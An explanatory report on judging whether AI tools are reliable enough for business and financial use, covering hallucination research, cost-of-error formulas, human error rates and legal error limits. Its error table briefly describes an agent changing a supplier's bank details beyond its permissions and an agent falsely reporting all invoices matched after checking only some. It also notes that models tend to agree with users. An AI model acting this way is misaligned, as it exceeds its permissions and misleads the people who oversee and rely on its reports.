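# Deciding whether an AI tool is reliable enough for business and financial use

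## What these tools do and what counts as an error

A language model is a computer system, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code or figures in response to a request. Companies use language models to answer customers, read contracts and invoices, build spreadsheets, keep accounts and prepare payments. At the end of 2026, the leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The strongest model that anyone can download and run is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

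All AI tools make mistakes, and the same mistake can be trivial in one use and expensive in another. A wrong name in meeting notes wastes a minute of someone's time, but a business may lose an entire payment if the account number in the payment file is wrong. Whether a tool is reliable enough therefore depends on how it is used, and judging this requires some idea of how the tool works and what should count as an error.

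### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust it, typically using human ratings, until it follows instructions and gives useful replies. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, describes two side effects that matter just as much in an office. The model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, so it may give the old value of a tax rate that changed later. The second stage also makes the model tend to agree with the user, so an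 accountant who asks whether a reconciliation looks right is more likely to get a yes than one who asks what is wrong with it.

This procedure does not involve looking up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different answers, all confident and wrong. One answer named an investment fund and the exchange it supposedly trades on. Plausible false statements like these are called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation. Grammar and spelling recur in millions of sentences, so the model learns them almost perfectly, but a fact that occurs only once follows no pattern the model could infer it from. For a simplified case, they prove that after pretraining, the rate of false answers about a type of fact is at least roughly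 the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes the training text has no errors, so cleaning the data would not remove the problem. The result applies only to models fresh from pretraining, and later training lowers the rate. Still, much of what a finance department handles is this kind of one-off fact, such as a supplier's bank details or clause 14 of a lease, and most of it never appeared in any training text.

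Kalai and colleagues attribute later training's failure to teach models to say "I don't know" to the way answers are scored. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has some chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, gave no credit for "I don't know". The 2026 version also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered the accuracy score, because some of the withheld answers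 were right. A bank might well want this remedy even though a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it.

Two runs of the same request can also give different answers. The software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, yet identical requests often still give different answers. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

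This variation comes from the servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a result. That order depends partly on how many requests a server is handling at once, and a changed digit occasionally alters which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. With rewritten software, the engineers got a thousand identical texts, but a test batch took 42 seconds instead of 26. A firm that rents a model over the internet cannot control how busy the servers are.

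A tool can give different answers to the same question without making an error. If it answers once that Feynman was born in Queens and another time that he was born in New York City, both answers are correct. A tool can also return the same wrong total a thousand times. Consistency, meaning how far repeated attempts at one task give the same result, is therefore separate from accuracy. So is calibration, which is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

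### What documents, calculators and other tools change

Most firms use a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions. Many harnesses include retrieval, which searches the firm's own documents or the web for passages relevant to the request and gives them to the model, so that it can consult the lease or invoice as it writes its answer. Retrieval can supply the one-off facts that training cannot, and Kalai and colleagues count it and tool use among the effective remedies. But they caution that when the search finds nothing useful, the model still has its trained habit of guessing. Searching also doesn't help with miscalculation. Kalai and colleagues asked one 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the request and there was nothing to look up. A related model, DeepSeek-R1,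 which writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, counted correctly.

Arithmetic errors are usually fixed with a calculator, or with a short program that the model writes and the harness runs. The calculation is then exact, but the model may still supply the wrong numbers. If it skips a line of an invoice, the total will be wrong even though the remaining lines were added correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that a calculator and a database of questions and answers could form a system that never hallucinates, provided it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have rather narrow use, but any firm can reduce the ways a tool can go wrong by limiting the kinds of request it accepts.

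An agent is a language model that works through several steps and uses software tools, so it can change records or move money. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the task and a list of tools. The model writes a line of text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a supplier number to look up. The harness runs the tool and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the model writes a closing message. Because the model can only write text, the harness posts any entries or releases any payments, and it can also block them. Two firms that rent the same model may therefore have very different error rates, so a judgement of reliability has to cover the whole deployment, meaning one model in one harness, with its data, permissions and checks, used for one purpose in one organisation.

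An AI tool may give an answer, produce a finished document or take an action, and errors cause harm differently in each case. Someone normally reads an answer before acting on it, and can ask again. A document contains many statements, any of which may be wrong. If a report has 40 figures and each has a 99.5% chance of being right, about 18% of such reports will contain at least one wrong figure, assuming errors are independent. An action takes effect whether or not anyone reads about it. A firm can correct a ledger entry the next morning, but it may never recover a payment to the wrong account.

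### The older models that banks already know

Banks relied on models long before language models existed, and their habits of testing come from those. A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a score or a category, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a flag on a suspicious card transaction. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, uses the word "model" for methods that turn input data into "quantitative estimates". One of the tests it describes is outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what then happened in the world. For a credit score this is fairly straightforward: the borrower repays or does not, and after a year or two the lender can count. (Only fairly, because a lender never learns how the applicants it turned away would have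 behaved.)

Generative models, which include language models, create new content, and usually no later event shows whether that content was right. Two good summaries of the same contract may not share a sentence, so somebody has to decide what a summary must contain and then read it. The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The distinction between generative and predictive models is not strict, however, because a language model can also do a predictive model's job. If its whole task is to read an invoice and return the due date, each output has one right value and anyone with the invoice can count the errors.

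Experience with generative tools is also shorter. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, reports on a June 2024 workshop of finance and technology experts. Of the 32 who answered, about 85% said their organisations already used language models, mostly for internal work such as summarising reports and extracting data. Only three of 20 said their organisations used them in dealings with the public. A year later, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, still found that most AI in financial firms was predictive and that generative tools were largely confined to helping employees. One regional institution, for instance, was piloting a chatbot that answered staff questions about the institution's policies. Both reports are old by the standards of this field, but their findings help explain why methods for measuring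 error are much better established for credit scores than for agents.

### Kinds of error

Most errors in business use fall into six categories, though a single bad output can belong to two of them. The examples are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A reply to a supplier cites a late-payment clause that the contract does not contain | The contract |
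| Wrong figure | A cost report shows 1.42 million where the ledger has 1.24 million | The ledger |
| Omission | A summary of a loan agreement leaves out the bank's right to demand early repayment | The full agreement, read through |
| Misread instruction | The request was for invoices more than 30 days overdue; the list shows invoices more than 30 days old | The request, and what the person meant by it |
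| Unauthorised action | An agent with the task of clearing a failed payment changes the supplier's bank details to get it through | The log of the agent's actions, set against its permissions |
| False report that work is done | The closing message states that all 60 invoices match their purchase orders, but the agent opened only 41 | The log, or the records themselves |

Omissions are harder to notice than invented clauses or wrong figures, because the missing material isn't on the page to be questioned, and a reader who asks for a summary usually hasn't read the agreement. False reports are also hard to notice. An agent's closing message is generated text like any other, so it can differ from the harness's log of what the tools did, and few people open the log when the message is reassuring.

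Unauthorised actions differ from other errors because the agent may still have completed its task. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion piece for bankers, Galletti (2026) argues that an agent can take an unexpected step in pursuit of its goal, that the weakness this creates is hard to spot at the time, and that the trouble can compound while the agent keeps working in the bank's systems. A test that checks only whether the payment went through would count such a run as a success.

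Whether even a simple figure is correct can depend on how it is used. If an invoice is for 10,000 euros plus 2,000 euros of value-added tax, a tool that returns "10,000" is right for a report on costs in a firm that reclaims the tax, but 2,000 euros short for the payment. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of error does not cover such cases, and give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The harm an error does also varies with use. As Kalai and colleagues note, a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and a sign that overstates the limit is worse than a small mistake in help given to a student. With payments, the direction of the error matters too, because a supplier is more likely to report an underpayment than an overpayment.

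So the error rate that concerns a firm is the share of finished pieces of work containing an error that matters for the use. Whether a tool is reliable enough depends on what the firm uses it for, how it compares with whoever or whatever does the work now, and how its output is checked. The use determines which errors matter and how many of them the firm can accept, which is its error tolerance. The current method has errors too, such as the mistakes a clerk makes when keying in invoices. If a person compares every amount with the invoice before the money leaves, the firm can use a worse model than if it pays at once, as long as that person really does find the errors.

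## How much error a given use can bear

A firm can work out its error tolerance by comparing the total cost, including the cost of mistakes, of three options: acting on the tool's output at once, having a person check it first, or leaving the work to a clerk. The cheapest option depends mainly on how often the tool is wrong and how much a mistake costs.

### Three ways to process an invoice

Running the tool costs c per item. A share p of the items contain an error that matters, and each of these errors costs the firm L on average if nobody catches it. A check costs r per item and catches a share k of the errors (the catch rate). Processing an item by hand costs m, and a clerk makes errors that matter at a rate q.

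| Way of working | Average cost per item |
|---|---|
| Tool, unchecked | c + pL |
| Tool, with a person checking | c + r + (1 − k)pL |
| By hand | m + qL |

A check adds r to the cost of each item and reduces the expected loss by kpL. It saves money when kpL is larger than r, that is, when p is larger than r/(kL). The cost of the tool doesn't affect this, because the firm pays it with or without the check.

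In this invented example, a firm uses an AI tool to process supplier invoices. The tool costs $0.10 an invoice, and an error costs $400 on average. Checking the tool's work costs $2 an invoice and catches 80% of the errors. A clerk costs $6 an invoice and gets 0.5% of them wrong, so manual processing costs $6 plus 0.5% of $400, or $8. Checking saves money once the tool's error rate exceeds 2/(0.8 × 400), or 0.625%. A checked invoice costs $2.10 plus $80 times the error rate, which reaches the $8 cost of manual processing at an error rate of 7.375%. Above that rate, manual processing is cheaper.

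| Tool's error rate | Monthly cost, unchecked | Monthly cost, checked | Monthly cost, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $13,000 | $23,400 | $80,000 |
| 2% | $81,000 | $37,000 | $80,000 |
| 10% | $401,000 | $101,000 | $80,000 |

So the same firm can tolerate an error rate of 0.625% from a tool that works alone and 7.375% from one with a checker behind it. If the firm had nobody to do the checking, the tool alone would still be cheaper than the clerk up to 1.975%. A cheaper option can still let through more errors. At an error rate of 7%, the checker misses about 140 wrong invoices a month, while clerks would have made about 50 mistakes, and the firm saves money only because it spends less on labour. If it wants no more errors than it has now, the limit for the checked tool falls to 2.5%.

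These thresholds depend heavily on the catch rate. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people inspecting spreadsheets catch 60% of errors on average. At that rate, checking pays only when the error rate is between 0.83% and about 3.7%. The formulas leave out the cost of correcting an error once someone has found it, but this matters much less. At $6 a correction, the original lower threshold would rise from 0.625% to about 0.63%.

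The error rate above which checking saves money differs widely between uses. If an error in meeting notes costs $5, a check costs $1, and checks catch the same 80% of errors, that rate is 25%. For a large wire transfer, where an error costs $50,000 and a check costs $2, it is 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 transfers. A firm would need tens of thousands of test transfers to show that a tool's error rate is below that, so in practice somebody should check every transfer.

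### Where the rule comes from

Factories have used almost the same rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the version in *Out of the Crisis*, a book by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. Otherwise it should inspect none. In Deming's example, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company tested every circuit anyway, which wasted almost $18 per television.

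Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect, so it doesn't include a catch rate. It also assumes that the defect rate is stable. SPC for Excel warns that a factory that stops inspecting should still sample often enough to know that nothing has changed. This applies at least as much to an AI tool whose supplier can replace the model.

The formulas above use an average error rate, but some invoices are harder to read than others. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, now called the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If the invoice tool gave a trustworthy probability of error for each invoice, the firm could release those below 0.625% unchecked, check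 those between 0.625% and 7.5%, and give the rest to a clerk. The upper cut-off would be 7.5% instead of 7.375% because the firm would already have spent the ten cents on the tool.

A tool's confidence scores need to be well calibrated, because wrong answers with high scores will pass a confidence cut-off. But the gain from correcting the scores can be small. In a worked example in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and accepting every answer gives an average loss of 0.306 per item, corrected scores reduced the loss by at most 0.028 per item compared with a single cut-off on the original scores.

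The loss varies between items too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. In Elkan's example, a bank must decide whether to approve a card transaction. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing is worth $20 if the transaction is fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it is legitimate. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 transaction only once it passes about 15%. The same reasoning applies to the invoice firm. If its tool is wrong 0.3% of the time, checking every invoice wastes money, but checking still pays for any invoice on which an error would cost more than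 about $830.

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to language models. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses C points. The model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). In their main setting C is 2, so the model needs 73% confidence to answer if an error loses 10 points, and 97% if it loses 100. They then scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer because information was missing or a premise was false. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and the older GPT-5 only 61%, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher overall (0.735 against 0.730 on a scale from 0 to 1) because it refused more of the unanswerable ones. The penalties for wrong answers were based on language models' judgements of which mistakes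 would be worse. Still, a firm that chooses a model on accuracy alone may get one that answers when it should refuse.

### Estimating the loss

Most firms have only a rough idea of what an error costs them. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the "price of error" as the amount a firm would pay to avoid one error, and show how to estimate it for a medical diagnosis. They start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. A doctor faces a lawsuit roughly once in 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. About one error in 1,500 therefore leads to a lawsuit, so the expected cost of an error is $333. The paper also gives the answer as "about $1,000", so the method yields an order of magnitude at best.

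A rough estimate of the loss per error is often enough. If the loss per invoice error could be anywhere from $200 to $800, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile lies between 0.31% and 1.25%. A tool with a 2% error rate needs a checker anywhere in that range, so the firm has no reason to refine the estimate. Zellinger and Thomson recommend doing this kind of calculation across a range of prices.

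All the costs in a comparison must also be measured from the same starting point. Elkan found that the cost table in a published set of German loan data breaks this rule. It assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The 1 is profit missed compared with making a loan that the customer repays, whereas the 5 for a default is money lost compared with making no loan. If the bank measures everything from its position before the decision, turning away either customer costs nothing, and lending to a good one earns 1. A firm would make a similar mistake with invoices if it subtracted the saved wages from the tool's cost and then compared the result with the full cost of manual work.

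Once a firm counts the cost of errors, the price of the model usually matters little. Zellinger and Thomson compared models on difficult mathematics questions and found that, if speed did not matter, models that reason step by step were worth their higher running cost once a mistake cost more than one cent. Those models are now old and bookkeeping is a different task, but the same calculation applies. If a better model cost the invoice firm $1 an invoice instead of $0.10, and nobody checked its output, it would pay for itself by cutting the error rate by 0.225 percentage points.

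### Common uses, from casual to regulated

The order below is a judgement based on the size of the loss, the chance that someone notices the error in time, and who bears the loss. The three percentages are the checking thresholds from the invented examples.

| Use | Tolerance for unchecked errors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and first drafts | Very high | The author rewrites the text anyway |
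| Internal meeting notes | High (25%) | The people who were there can spot a mistake, and it costs them minutes |
| Answers to staff about company policy | Moderate | The policy is there to consult, but some staff will act on the answer alone |
| Budgets and forecasts in spreadsheets | Fairly low | One wrong cell can change the total, and colleagues reuse the file |
| Summaries of contracts | Low | Omissions are hard to see, and someone may sign on the strength of the summary |
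| Answers to customers | Low | The customer may act on a wrong answer, and the firm may have to honour it |
| Ledger entries | Low | The firm can correct them, but until then they distort every report that uses them |
| Supplier payments | Very low (0.625%) | The money leaves, and recovering it depends on the recipient |
| Large wire transfers and changes of bank details | Almost none (0.005%) | One error can cost more than the tool saves in years |
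| Decisions on credit | Very low, within legal limits | The applicant bears much of the loss and can rarely see the error |
| Financial statements, tax returns and regulatory filings | Almost none for errors that would mislead a reader | Investors and authorities rely on them, and the firm is answerable for what they contain |

A use can change places with its circumstances. Meeting notes that record a board's decision on a dividend, for instance, belong near the bottom.

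### What an average cost leaves out

Errors that cost $400 on average can carry very different risks. Suppose 999 invoice errors in 1,000 cost $200 and the remaining one costs $200,000, so the average is still $400. With an error rate of 0.6%, the firm would have about 720 errors a year and roughly an even chance of at least one $200,000 loss. Whether it could survive that loss depends on its finances. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, studied 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures, most of them severe. One mistyped date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million, which was less than 0.01% of its assets. An arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks group that was already fragile.

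Engineers in dangerous industries set a separate limit for the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The paper leaves safety out of AI agents' overall average score, because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time can still have an excellent average. A firm can likewise limit the amount an AI tool may pay without a second approval, whatever the tool's error rate.

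How much an error costs also depends on whether anyone can undo it. In 2003, a trader at the power company TransAlta misaligned some bids while cutting and pasting. The bids were binding, and the company lost $24 million. In 2026, Sutter County in California received about $80 million too much in state education money because of a shifted row in a spreadsheet. As Thorne and Collins report, the county noticed and gave the money back, so a mistake more than three times as large did far less damage. A firm that estimates L from past errors it reversed will set it too low for actions it can't reverse.

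A firm usually measures p and L from the errors it knows about, so it misses those that nobody reports, and suppliers who are overpaid may keep quiet. If only half the wrong invoices are discovered, a recorded error rate of 0.4% means a true rate of 0.8%, which is above the threshold for checking. In Gallatin County, Montana, taxpayers overpaid by $8.5 million because of an unnoticed spreadsheet error, and when it was discovered, the fire department's budget had to shrink to make up the difference.

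The formulas also give the same result whether errors arrive one at a time or all together. A tool with an error rate of 0.6% might get 60 invoices wrong every month, or none for eleven months and then 720 in the twelfth, when a large supplier changes its invoice layout. Both cost $288,000 a year on average. But 60 errors a month are a routine expense, while 720 at once could empty the account in a week. Software can spread one mistake quickly even without AI. In 2026, a single faulty spreadsheet upload led the City of Austin to overpay 675 employees.

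Finally, L is normally the firm's own loss, but other people may bear most of the harm. The $333 for a wrong diagnosis is what the error costs the doctor in lawsuits, and most patients never sue. In lending, the bank loses money when it lends to someone who defaults, but the applicant bears the loss when the bank refuses a reliable borrower. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany. On average, respondents would have let a credit-scoring system wrongly mark 58 of every 979 reliable borrowers as bad risks to catch 20 of the 21 who would default. Those 58 borrowers would probably have set a lower limit. This is one reason the law sets limits that a firm cannot exceed to save money.

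### Whether the human error rate is the right standard

Firms already accept some mistakes from their clerks, so it seems fair to require only that a tool do no worse. The cost formulas partly support this, since a firm that rejects a tool with an error rate of 0.3% in favour of clerks with a rate of 0.5% gets more errors and pays more for them. But a firm can use the human rate as a standard only if it knows that rate, and few firms have measured it.

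The best measurements come from outside accounting. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008, and *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives error rates for four sites of a single project. For spreadsheets, Panko combined 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, and separately collected results from intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use. *Kale* (2026) describes an experiment in which people performed operations known to cause trouble in ordinary spreadsheet programs. Few figures on invoices are public. *Spend management*, a page by Amazon Business, which sells purchasing services, attributes some to the benchmarking organisation APQC. APQC collects data from 2,305 companies on the share of payments that are right first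 time, but shows the results only to members.

| Work done by people | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in data once | 0.29% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Two people typing in the same data, with differences resolved | 0.14% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Finding data in medical records and copying it out | 6.57% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Typing in data at four sites of one project | 0.02% to 2.12% of fields | *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* |
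| Building a spreadsheet in a laboratory study | 3.9% of cells | Panko |
| Spreadsheets in real use | 94% contained an error | Panko |
| Spreadsheet operations known to be risky | 30% to 83% for four of the five risks studied | *Kale* |
| Processing invoices | About 2% in weak or manual departments, under 0.5% in strong or automated ones | Amazon Business, citing APQC |

Most of these rates are per field or per cell, but the invoice example requires a rate per invoice, which can be much higher. At the West African site where 2.12% of fields were wrong, 44% of the participants' records contained at least one error. If a clerk types ten fields per invoice with an error rate of 0.29% per field, about 2.9% of invoices will contain a mistake, though many of those mistakes will not matter. Errors also compound in spreadsheets, where a total that depends on 100 cells has a 63% chance of being affected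 if the error rate is 1% per cell. Different ways of counting can also change an error rate by a factor of two or more, as Garza and colleagues note.

The 0.5% in the invoice example is therefore plausible for a well-run department, but no firm should assume that its own clerks match it. If the clerks' true rate were 2%, processing an invoice by hand would cost $14 instead of $8, and a checked tool would be cheaper even with an error rate of almost 15%. People are also poor judges of their own error rate. Panko argues that we notice few of the errors we make, and that experience beyond about six months does little to reduce them. A firm therefore has to count its clerks' errors on a sample of real invoices, using the same definition of an error as it uses for the tool.

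Many people want machines to make fewer errors than humans. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked staff in a Danish radiology department what error rate they would accept in reading knee X-rays. The 44 people in the analysis accepted 11.3% from a colleague and 6.8% from an AI system, although experts had measured error rates of 10% to 14% for humans and 13% for the AI on that task. But in the much larger German survey, Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference between the error rates people accepted from algorithms and from experts. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with eye disease cared much more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

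There is a sensible argument for holding machines to a stricter standard than people. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, pointed out that a radiologist may miss a few cancers in a day, whereas an AI's error could be systematic and therefore catastrophic. Similarly, a tool that handles all of a company's invoices can misread the same layout every time, while ten clerks with the same error rate will tend to misread different invoices on different days.

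Buying tools from several suppliers gives less protection against error than it would if the tools made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A second model used to check the first is therefore likely to repeat some of its errors. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of that fifth were no doubt weak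 candidates whom any sensible method would reject.

The size of the effect is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together because some questions are hard, and people would fail on those too. This weakens the evidence in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. An event that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the others, and two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. The result of Kim and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because a hard question does not by itself determine which wrong answer a model picks, although a tempting wrong option might attract people as well. Human errors can also be systematic, as when a whole department uses a spreadsheet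 with a bad formula.

A tool and a clerk may make errors at the same rate but of different kinds, and a firm's existing controls mostly suit the clerk's. For example, an international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits, which expose almost any mistyped character. But if a tool copies a valid account number from the wrong invoice, the check digits will be correct and the payment will go through. A firm should therefore compare the cost of the errors as well as their rate, by testing the tool on a sample of past invoices and checking which of its mistakes the present controls would have stopped.

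## Error limits set by law and professional rules

A firm may calculate that it can afford more errors than the law allows. A few financial rules set a numerical limit on error, such as how far a stated interest rate may be from the true one. More often, a rule requires statements to be true or fair and states no margin for error. Other rules, including most written with AI in mind, cover how a firm chooses, tests and supervises its systems. Hardly any rules give an accuracy figure for AI, and most apply the same way whether a clerk, a calculator or a language model did the work.

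### Rules that give a number

US lenders must tell borrowers the annual percentage rate (APR), which is the yearly cost of a loan including most fees. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on disclosing the cost of credit, a stated APR counts as accurate if it is within 1/8 of a percentage point of the correct figure. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 1026.22 Determination of annual percentage rate*, allows 1/4 of a point for irregular loans, such as a building loan paid out in stages. The 1/8-point margin also applies to credit cards. For example, CFPB's *Comment for 1026.14*, official guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, lets a lender state an exact rate of 14.33333% as 14.33%, 14.3% or even 14 1/4%.

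Suppose a bank lends $10,000 for three years at 9% interest, with 36 monthly payments of $318. With no fees, the APR is 9%. But the bank also withholds a $50 arrangement fee, and the AI tool that prepares the disclosure leaves it out. The borrower receives only $9,950 and makes the same payments, so the correct APR is 9.34%, which is 12 times the monthly rate at which those payments are worth $9,950 today. The tool's 9% is 0.34 points too low, nearly three times the permitted error. A missed fee of about $18 would use up the whole APR margin. It would also exceed Regulation Z's separate limit on errors in the finance charge, the cost of the credit in dollars, which is $10 on an ordinary loan of this size.

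The rule allows larger errors for mortgages. CFPB's *Comment for 1026.22* describes a lender that leaves $75 out of the finance charge, an omission small enough to be allowed. The resulting APR also counts as accurate, even if it is off by more than 1/8 of a percentage point. The lender could not use an APR that corresponds to a $100 omission, however, because its actual error was $75.

Regulation Z also has a defence for faulty tools. A wrong APR is not in itself a violation if it came from an error in a calculation tool that the lender used in good faith, provided that the lender promptly stops using the tool for disclosures and reports the error to the regulator in writing. This defence may not help much with a language model. Under the commentary, the lender is expected to have taken reasonable steps to verify the tool beforehand, and the defence does not generally cover incorrect data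 entry. If a model overlooks a fee and passes the remaining figures to a calculator that works correctly, the mistake seems closer to incorrect data entry than to an error in the calculation tool.

These margins limit the size of the error in each disclosure, so a lender that discloses 99 APRs accurately must still keep the hundredth within the margin. Nacha, which writes the rules for the ACH network that carries direct debits and direct deposits between US banks, provides a better example of a limit on the share of errors. It limits the share of a firm's debits that can come back unpaid.

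| Reason for the return | Level | If the firm exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer did not authorise the debit | 0.5% | The firm's bank has to get the rate down |
| The account is closed, does not exist or has an invalid number | 3% | Nacha may open an inquiry |
| Any reason | 15% | Nacha may open an inquiry |

In an example from Nacha's *Unauth Return Rate Infographics 2025* (2025), a firm with 300 unauthorised returns in April and 200 in May, out of 100,000 debits over the two months, is exactly at the 0.5% limit. An inquiry at the higher levels has eight steps and does not automatically lead to enforcement, according to Nacha's *DFI Checklists for Implementation* (2019). The limit for unauthorised debits used to be 1%, and the first proposal to halve it, in 2011, failed for lack of support, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Is it the right time for lower ACH return rate thresholds*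 (2013).

The invoice firm from the earlier example pays suppliers rather than collecting money, so these levels would not apply to its payments. They would apply if it used the same tool to set up debits from customers, and misreading one account number in 30 could take it past the 3% level. The return rate would count only debits that a bank or customer sends back, so it would not include a debit that took slightly too much from the right account if nobody complained.

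### Materiality in financial statements

Accountants and auditors judge whether an error is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Many accountants start from a rule of thumb that a misstatement of less than 5% is too small to matter. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, considers a company whose errors overstated its profit by 4%. It accepts the 5% figure as a first step, but says that exclusive reliance on it "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's view and is not a rule, though accountants still follow it.

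The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material, such as when it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations. If analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and the true figure is $0.99, an error of about 1% is enough to hide the shortfall. A small error can also be material if it turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, or raises the managers' bonuses. How precisely the item can be measured also matters. A bank balance leaves less room for error than an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

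If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its costs by the same amount and the profit is correct. A test of a tool that codes thousands of entries could therefore miss large errors if it compares only the final profit with the true one. Small errors also add up. In the invoice example, a tool with a 2% error rate and a checker who catches 80% of its mistakes would let through 480 wrong invoices a year. If each misstates the accounts by $400 in the same direction, the total is $192,000. That is about 1% of profit for a company that earns $20 million and almost 10% for one that earns $2 million, so the same tool might be acceptable for the first company but not the second.

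US listed companies must also keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and this duty covers even immaterial items. In the SEC staff's view, insignificant errors from systems or routine processes generally do not break the rule, and a company need not spend a great deal to correct small ones. But leaving a known error in place is unlikely to be reasonable if correcting it would be cheap and quick. A company can therefore tolerate a few trivial coding errors from its AI tool, but its position is weaker if someone has found a pattern in them and the company has not acted.

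In practice, managers also don't always treat errors above 5% of earnings as material. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examined letters in which the SEC had questioned companies about accounting errors. In most of the cases, managers judged the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. They usually acknowledged this and argued from other measures. These cases had all drawn the regulator's attention, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that a company can't derive an error tolerance for an AI tool from the 5% figure.

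### Duties to tell the truth

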